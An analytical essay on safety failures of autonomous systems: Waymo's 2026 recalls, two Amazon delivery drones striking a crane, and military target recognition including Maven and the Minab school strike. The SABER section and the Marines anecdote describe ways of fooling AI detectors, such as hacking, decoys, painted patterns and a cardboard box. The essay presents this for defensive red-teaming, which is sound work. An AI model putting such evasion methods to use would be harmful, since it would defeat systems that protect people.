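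Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists this restriction as the interim remedy for the 3,871 recalled vehicles. The recall was Waymo's sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

The update that followed was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there and allowed remote workers to do more if a car entered a zone. Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

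According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), at least eight cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software to reduce the risk. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction. These incidents involved Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall had covered only the fifth.

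The day after those three entries, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a patrol car does this by weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A detector can identify a police car from one image, but to recognise a rolling roadblock, the software has to follow the police car's movement for several seconds and infer that nobody should pass.

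California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department cited three cars in construction zones near Burlingame as well as the roadblock. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide on 18 November and filed two recalls the next day.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls. The first was issued because cars may enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and had no final remedy yet. The second followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed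 an update for this problem on 6 November.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the second fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. This suggests that the software did not retain the order once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe similarly lost a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her class, while some production cars keep a hidden road sign in memory for a minute. A test on single images would not reveal the Waymo fault, because the detector has nothing to find in an image where a lorry hides the officer.

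Rivers takes the vehicle count from the recall documents, which list 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls. The figure of 3,871 in another press report is the total from the June recall.

| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | Interim restriction | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars set off before the bus had finished loading or unloading | None | Installed by 17 November 2025, now under review |
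| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for deep water but did not stop | Fewer roads and weather conditions | In development when filed |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars passed closure signs and drove between cones | Limited freeway driving | Installed by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving | In development |
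| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for an officer's signals | None | Installed by 6 November 2026 |

Keeping the cars off freeways is the most reliable of these restrictions, because the software can enforce it with a map alone, without having to recognise a closed freeway lane. But the cars still drive on city streets, which also have cones, closed lanes and police directing traffic.

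The restriction also stops Waymo from collecting new evidence from driverless freeway trips, so the company has to test the next remedy in simulation, on closed tracks or with safety drivers. More than three months passed between the June remedy and the first of the eight autumn incidents, so a few weeks without an incident after the next remedy would be weak evidence that it works.

### Who has to approve the software

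No federal agency has to approve driving software before a company puts it on American roads. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. No standard sets a test for how well software drives. Waymo's recall reports on school buses, floods and freeway construction list no violated standard. The company was reporting safety defects, which federal law requires manufacturers to remedy even if the vehicle meets every standard.

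NHTSA therefore acts mainly after something has gone wrong. It can demand information, investigate and press for a recall. If Waymo failed to answer the December 2025 questions, it could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a series of related violations. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes, but it may not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A query can lead to a demand for a new or broader recall. The current query opened more than a year after the Atlanta incident, and the cars continued to operate in the meantime.

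California requires separate DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Regulators can restrict or suspend the permits they grant. After the incidents of November 2026, the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It did not have to wait for a collision or a federal finding of a defect.

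Permits are a limited safeguard. Waymo already had permission to drive in California when its cars entered the construction zones, so the permit process had not prevented the failures. The ban applied only in that state, and the nationwide halt was Waymo's own decision. Under the UN rules adopted in June 2026, by contrast, an authority or assessor would review the manufacturer's safety case. The United States could adopt one version of those rules but has not done so.

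### Fewer crashes and repeated failures

According to Rivers, Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. When it announced the November recalls, the company also described its record as better than "statistically comparable human benchmarks". The recalls are compatible with these claims, because a fleet can have few crashes and still repeat the same mistake.

Luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference if the crash counts are big enough. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had five. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's expected number of crashes would be about 10.5, which is still a reduction of almost 90%.

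Making the comparison fair is harder. The human figures need to come from similar roads, times of day and weather, and crashes must be counted the same way for human drivers and robotaxis. A robotaxi records every contact, but people often don't report minor collisions, so serious crashes are the better basis for comparison. Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. It can lower its crash rate without improving the software by keeping them off flooded roads and freeways, so a fair benchmark would exclude those roads for human drivers too.

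Crash rates average over all driving, so they are a poor way to find a rare failure. None of the school bus violations that Waymo traced to the August release caused a collision, so they added nothing to its crash rate. If the cars made 54 illegal passes a year and one in 1,000 hit a child, there would be one such crash in about 18 years, too few to reveal the problem in the fleet's crash rate. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. If each car met buses as often as before, that fleet would make about 360 illegal passes a year and hit a child about once every three years.

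The absence of collisions in the closed freeway lanes is also weak evidence of safety. With 11 entries and no collisions, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per entry is about 24%, even if the entries were independent. Road workers in a closed lane do not expect traffic, so the DMV had reason to act on the entries even though none had caused a collision.

Recalls and violations show that a particular failure exists, and sometimes that a remedy did not end it, but they don't give a failure rate unless somebody also counts the encounters that went well. They also don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers, who aren't subject to recalls. Five other vehicles also passed the school bus in Austin.

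The number of recalls is an even poorer measure. Waymo monitors its entire fleet and can find a fault that a company with less data would overlook. It may also file a recall after correcting the software. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that Waymo filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over software that predated its 7 November 2024 release.

The most useful figures for a school district or road crew would be Waymo's violations per encounter with a stopped school bus or closed lane, broken down by software version, and the same rate for human drivers. Waymo has the driving records to calculate its own rate, but the public doesn't have the number of encounters or the total number of violations.

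## Two Amazon delivery drones and a crane

Delivery drones, like robotaxis, have nobody on board to spot obstacles. On the morning of 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. Workers had raised the crane after Amazon's crew made its morning check for obstacles, which probably explains why the planned route passed through it. The NTSB has not said why neither drone detected the crane and flew around it.

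### From the rooftop scan to the second impact

The times below come from the NTSB's records of the two collisions, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
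| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 9:49:03 | Its data end about 150 feet west of the crane, at a height of about 200 feet |
| 9:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58:04 | It starts to descend from about 200 feet |
| 9:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane, at a height of about 60 feet |

The air was calm and visibility was ten miles, so fog and dust are unlikely explanations. Both drones were flying east, roughly towards the sun, but by then it was about 40 degrees above the horizon.

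The recorded heights do not quite agree. The crane's operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. At its top cruising speed of 73 mph, the first drone would have covered the last 150 feet in 1.4 seconds. Even in free fall, it would have dropped only about 32 feet in that time. Either the operator's estimate was too low, the drone had slowed down, or its altitude reading was too high. Inspectors found paint from the drones on the crane, and where it sits on the boom could settle the question.

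Amazon stopped flying in Tolleson for two days. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, the company said it was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology". It still added visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstructions such as cranes. The NTSB's records for both collisions have the status "factual report" and give no probable cause.

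### A map for the route and cameras for the yard

According to Amazon's account of its safety tests, its planning software builds a detailed model of the area before a flight and draws a path around known obstacles such as buildings, bridges and power lines. The ground crews' rooftop scans, one in the morning and one around midday, are meant to catch what has changed. If the scans take place at 7:00 and noon, a crane that goes up at a random time between them goes unnoticed for an average of two and a half hours.

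Official records might not have helped either. Away from airports, US builders must notify the FAA only of structures more than 200 feet high, and the operator estimated that this boom was just below that height.

The MK30 also has cameras and machine-learning programs that recognise people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. Amazon says the drone uses them to look for things that satellite images may have missed, such as trampolines and clotheslines, as it descends to deliver a package, and to determine whether to dodge another aircraft during the flight. Amazon tested how the drone responds to other aircraft by flying an aeroplane and a helicopter at it. The company lists construction cranes among its test equipment, but does not describe a drone flying towards one.

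In 2019, Amazon made a broader claim for an earlier design. It said the drone would compare images from several viewpoints to detect fixed objects, such as chimneys, on the way to a delivery. The drone would also avoid contact with objects that had not been there before, an ability Amazon called "independently safe". The FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) uses the same phrase for the MK30 but does not specify whether it covers fixed objects in cruising flight.

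### Why neither drone avoided the boom

The gap in the map explains why the drones took that route but not why they hit the boom, since a drone that detected it in time could have gone around it. The software may not have checked for fixed objects while the drones were cruising. This would fit Amazon's statement that the technology had no fault, since the drones would have worked as designed. It would also fit the remedy, which improved inspections from the ground but not, as far as Amazon has said, detection in the air. However, FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reports Amazon's claim that the drones can dodge planes, helicopters, balloons "and other obstacles".

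The detector may instead have been running and missed the boom. The crane had a 67-foot lattice extension, an open frame of thin tubes. The records give the boom's angle as 25 degrees. This is presumably measured from the vertical, since a boom 25 degrees above the ground would have to be about 467 feet long to reach 197 feet. If the extension continued the line of the boom, it made up roughly the top 60 feet, which includes the estimated points of impact.

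Such a frame is hard to detect from far enough away. Suppose the drone needs four seconds to confirm an obstacle and steer clear of it. At 73 mph, it must detect the boom from about 130 metres. At that distance, a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view would show a tube 10 centimetres thick as a line about 1.5 pixels wide. The whole frame is wider, but sky shows through it. The frame's repeating pattern also makes it harder for the software to match points between two images, which it must do to calculate distance.

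A third possibility is that the detector found the boom, but too late or in too few frames for a tracker to confirm it. The first drone's flight path shows no turn to avoid the boom up to the last recorded point.

A chance lapse is unlikely to happen twice in a row. Like the Waymo cars that entered the same closed lanes, the two drones presumably ran the same software, and they met the same boom on the same route. A detector that is switched off would fail both times, and so would one that cannot recognise a lattice. Separating these explanations requires data that neither Amazon nor the NTSB has published:

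| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The software did not look for fixed objects in cruise | Logs from ordinary flights contain no such detections, even near tall buildings |
| The detector ran but missed the boom | Logs show other fixed objects but not the boom, and replaying the images gives the same result |
| The system responded too late | Logs contain boxes around the boom, but no command to turn or climb in time |
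| The altitude reading was wrong | The paint marks are well below 200 feet |

The route file would also show whether the crane was missing from the map. If the crane was on the map, the fault would be in the planning software.

### Other crashes of the same model

Two of Amazon's MK30 drones had already crashed in December 2024 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, during tests of a software upgrade. The NTSB's probable cause for the 16 December crash, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. A drone normally stops its motors after landing, so software that wrongly calculated a height of zero might have cut the power in mid-air.

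Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with the sensors, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Two other MK30s had collided at Pendleton in September 2024, during tests of how the drones fly with a failed engine. Another test flight ended on 21 February 2025 in what NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) classifies as a collision with terrain or an object.

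Amazon had paused deliveries in January 2025 because dust could disturb an altitude sensor. It resumed them in April after making changes that the FAA approved, and said the problem had never caused a safety event in service.

MK30s have also hit cables. On 18 November 2025, one clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing after a delivery, and then made an emergency landing. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, after delivering a bottle of shampoo. Gil (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that it crashed onto a garage and became tangled in power lines.

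In 2019, Amazon called wire detection one of the hardest problems in low flight and said its drones could avoid wires when entering and leaving a yard. The two cable strikes make it more plausible that a drone could miss a crane's lattice boom, although a cable is far thinner.

In February 2026, an Amazon drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Gil gives no cause. Amazon's map should contain apartment buildings, so a missing entry is a less likely explanation than in Tolleson. The flight data would show whether the drone left its route or the route passed too close to the building.

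Amazon says such accidents are rare and that its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day. That may well be true, but most flights never encounter an unmapped obstacle, so a low crash rate is weak evidence that the drones can reliably avoid one.

### How engineers score collision avoidance

For collisions with other aircraft, engineers use the risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a collision with the avoidance system / chance of a collision without it.

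A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every collision, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. Testers usually simulate the same encounters with and without the system. Suppose 10,000 encounters lead to 200 collisions without it. With the system switched on, the detector misses the other aircraft in 20 of those 200 cases. In the remaining 180, the avoiding manoeuvre fails nine times. The system also causes four new collisions by turning the drone into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely. The risk ratio is

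(20 + 9 + 4) / 200 = 0.165.

The detector in this example finds 90% of the aircraft that matter, but the system prevents only 83.5% of collisions. With a perfect detector, the manoeuvre would still fail in 5% of the 200 cases, or ten. Adding the four new collisions gives a ratio of 0.07, and all of this remaining risk comes from how the drone responds.

ASTM F3442, an industry standard for detect-and-avoid systems on smaller drones, sets limits for this ratio. The ratio is based on near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It may be at most 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 for those that do not. The standard covers crewed aircraft, such as helicopters, light aeroplanes and crop dusters, but not cranes, so a drone could meet it and still hit a crane.

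Engineers could calculate a similar ratio for fixed obstacles. Suppose routes drawn without a map would run into 10,000 structures, the map removes all but ten of these conflicts, and the cameras prevent nine of those ten collisions. One collision remains, so the cameras have a risk ratio of 0.1. However, the obstacles missing from a map are not a random sample. Cranes are temporary and partly made of thin tubes, so they are likely to be both absent from the map and hard for cameras to detect. If the cameras prevented only two of the ten collisions, eight would remain.

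### Rules for flights beyond the operator's sight

The FAA's ordinary rules require the operator of a small drone to keep it in sight. Companies that want to fly farther need individual approval. Amazon's consists of an exemption and an air carrier certificate, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* on its deliveries around Detroit. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Amazon Prime Air* (2023) records that Amazon asked to use an earlier model's detect-and-avoid system to keep clear of other aircraft. One of the rules it asked to be exempted from requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

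The FAA plans to replace individual approvals with general rules, known as Part 108. It published a proposal in August 2025, and the law requires a final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December. Until it takes effect, operators need to meet only the conditions of their own approvals.

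The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the disputed parts of the proposal. Drones would have to give way to all crewed aircraft during take-off and landing, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Otherwise, they would have to give way only to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, and crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. Drones would need to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in that controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

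This could leave a large gap. If 80% of the aircraft a drone meets broadcast their position and the drone achieves a risk ratio of 0.18 against them, but it cannot detect the other 20%, its overall ratio is

0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.344,

unless the other pilots see the drone and avoid it. Many commenters doubted that pilots could reliably do so. Others objected that equipment for detecting silent aircraft would be too expensive and had not proved its value for safety. The FAA reopened the question for comments in January 2026.

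The detect-and-avoid duties in the FAA's summary cover only other aircraft, so an operator could meet them with a drone that relies entirely on a map to avoid cranes.

### Why the second drone took off

The first drone had already hit the crane when the second left Amazon's delivery centre, 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data ended. The crane's operator was still assessing the damage with the boom raised. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued in its response to the Part 108 proposal that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem".

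The public records do not show when Amazon learned of the first collision. Its staff may have noticed that the drone had stopped transmitting and assumed a radio fault. They may also have known that the drone was down but had no procedure for holding other flights, or the news may not have reached whoever released the second drone. Messages and control-room logs from those seven minutes would show which of these happened.

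A simple rule could have prevented the second collision without better detection. When a drone unexpectedly loses contact in flight, the operator would hold all departures on its route until someone knows why. False alarms would cause little disruption, because the held drones would still be on the ground. If one flight in 1,000 lost contact for a harmless reason, Amazon's current 6,000 flights a day would produce about six holds across its network. The operator could also recall drones already in the air. The second drone flew for more than a minute and a half before it reached the crane, and the MK30 can switch to vertical flight and land if its route becomes unsafe.

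## Target recognition on military drones

Military object detectors search drone and satellite images for vehicles, buildings and people. Commanders may use the results to decide what to attack, so mistakes are far more serious than Amazon's. The best-known American programme of this kind is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. In figures from 2024, its algorithms recognised objects less reliably than human analysts did. Detector scores also don't measure whether a target list is up to date. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 involved this kind of error, because a site on the list had changed its use. Amazon's map of Tolleson was out of date within about an hour of the morning scan, and armed forces can work from information that is years old.

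### Maven and the human analysts

Maven began as a way to relieve analysts who watched drone video for hours and made mistakes when tired. Its first product searched footage from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. After a week of combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The early trials used different images, so the drop from 80% to 60% does not mean that the software got worse. No newer comparison appears to be public, and the current algorithms may well do better.

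An accuracy figure also doesn't show how often the software mistakes a civilian object for a military one, which matters most in targeting. Suppose a drone films 100 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles. If the detector finds 60% of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks, it reports 60 real tanks and 100 false ones.

A detector that is worse than an analyst can still be useful, depending on how the two share the work. The table assumes that the 2024 figures are the share of objects found and that the analysts and the software make independent errors.

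| Arrangement | Objects found |
|---|---|
| Analysts view every image | 84% |
| Analysts and software both view every image, and either can report an object | 94% |
| Analysts view only what the software has flagged | 50% |
| Analysts work alone and have time for a tenth of the images | 8% |

The case for Maven rests mainly on the last two rows. According to The Kyiv Independent, Maven received far more data in Ukraine than people could sort unaided, although battlefield results were mixed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents the 18th Airborne Corps' work with Maven as an example of successful cooperation between the military and technology companies. The independence assumption makes the second row look better than it should, since snow or a camouflage net can hide a tank from both the analyst and the software.

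### An enemy who hides

An army may have only a few dozen pictures of an enemy's newest air-defence vehicle, whereas a carmaker can photograph pedestrians on any street. If a detector finds the vehicle in all 30 test images, its miss rate could still be almost 10% according to the zero-failure formula. If all 30 images show the same vehicle at the same parade, they provide little more evidence than a single test.

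The enemy can also change the conditions after the test. Suppose a detector finds 90% of uncovered vehicles and 20% of those under camouflage nets. If one vehicle in ten is under a net, it finds 83% overall. If the enemy then covers nine in ten, the same detector finds 27%. Reweighting the test results, as in rare-event simulation, doesn't solve this, because the enemy decides how many vehicles to cover.

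Decoys cause false detections. A detector trained on pictures of tanks will probably report an inflatable tank as a real one. If a field contains 20 tanks and 80 decoys, and the detector reports 90% of each as tanks, only 18 of its 90 reports are correct. A thermal camera may distinguish a cold decoy from a tank with a warm engine, unless the decoy contains a heater.

People can sometimes evade a detector with very little effort. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had spent six days with a team of Marines training a robot to detect people. Eight Marines then tried to touch the robot, which stood in the middle of a traffic circle, before it detected them, and all eight succeeded. According to Business Insider's retelling, two somersaulted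 for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked along with branches from a fir tree.

The robot's training data presumably showed people walking upright. A human guard would have noticed a cardboard box crossing a traffic circle, but the robot was meant to detect people, and a box does not resemble one.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that eight Marines worked out how to evade a robot's detection system in a day. Unlike the researchers who attacked sign recognition, they needed neither a copy of the software nor a computed pattern. Retraining the robot on cardboard boxes would stop that trick, but not new ones. This is only an anecdote about an early system, and a test with eight people looking for loopholes doesn't provide a detection rate for ordinary intruders.

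### SABER: attacking the system in the field

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme is setting up a red team to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy does. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA acknowledges that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and their access to the system. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the aim as a model team with its own tools.

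DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two machines for the exercises, a self-driving ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The attacking team can combine hacking with physical objects made to mislead a detector. It has to consider several sensors, because a painted pattern that fools a colour camera may not affect a thermal one.

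DARPA also varies how much the team knows about the system under attack. This matters because the published stop sign attacks lost most of their effect on cars whose software the attackers had never seen. An enemy may know just as little at first but learn more by capturing a drone.

SABER can reveal how these two machines fail and produce methods for testing others. It does not approve weapons for use.

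### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator.

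The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. Civil aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to a stated number per flight hour, whereas the directive assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A weapon could therefore pass with any error rate its reviewers found acceptable.

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Generally, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. It needs a new review if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Retraining a detector to recognise new camouflage might require a new review, but the directive does not specify how large a change has to be.

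Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming equipment such as missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how unclear the first exemption can be. If a commander sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives, the drones might recognise tanks but be unable to tell whether they are the ones the commander selected.

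The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore appears not to cover a detector on a surveillance drone or a planning program such as Maven, even when their output leads to a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

Outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon whether any weapon had gone through a review and got no answer, and DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon still disclosed little. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

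The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version had become public by early December. The memorandum aims to speed up the use of AI, but it also calls for robust systems and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is more than carmakers promise for their operational design domains. US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire resulting from AI targeting recommendations.

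Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether weapons have met the standards. The Director's office has shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half. The armed services still have to test their own weapons, but fewer people outside each programme can check whether those tests included snow, nets and decoys. The public record does not show which tests have received less scrutiny as a result.

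### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. Evidence collected by Just Security suggests they were American Tomahawk cruise missiles, so the strike probably did not result from a drone's detector misidentifying a building in flight.

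The error was in the information about the site. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports, says the US had identified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

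A building detector could have achieved a perfect score on the images of Minab, because there really was a building at that location. Under the law of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and this often depends on facts that a detector does not report:

| The detector reports | The attacker also needs to know |
|---|---|
| Building | Who uses it now |
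| Lorry | Whether it carries ammunition or food |
| Person with a rifle | Whether the person is a fighter, a civilian or somebody trying to surrender |
| Tank | Which side is using it |

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike differ. In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it is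 not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Palantir may have described its duties correctly, but its reply does not settle whether the system was safe to use. If staff relied on Maven to flag old information, they were using it as a runtime monitor. Somebody should then have tested it as one, for example by entering sites whose use had changed and counting how many it flagged, but nobody has published such a test.

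Warnings alone might not have been enough. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform contained such warnings.

These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but according to KEYT, an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was no final accounting. The inquiry remained unpublished in late October. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, human approval is a weak safeguard when it relies on an outdated target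 file.

### Faster planning and slower checks

Maven cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor. This speed can protect a force by letting it hit a missile launcher before the launcher fires or moves. Supporters can also point out that the old information about Minab came from people, and that tired analysts overlook things. Software that compared new satellite images with old ones might have detected the football pitch. That possibility is a good reason to build and test such software, but it isn't evidence that Maven made the comparison.

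The danger is that planning becomes faster while checking does not. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder. If an analyst needs an hour to check one site against recent images and other records, checking 1,000 sites in a day would take 42 analysts working around the clock. According to a summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg's investigation listed staff cuts among the causes of the strike.

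If 1% of the sites had changed from military to civilian use since the last review, about eight of the 760 unchecked sites would be wrongly listed as military. Raising the detector's accuracy from 60% to 100% would leave all eight on the list. To remove them, the force would have to check more sites or attack fewer.
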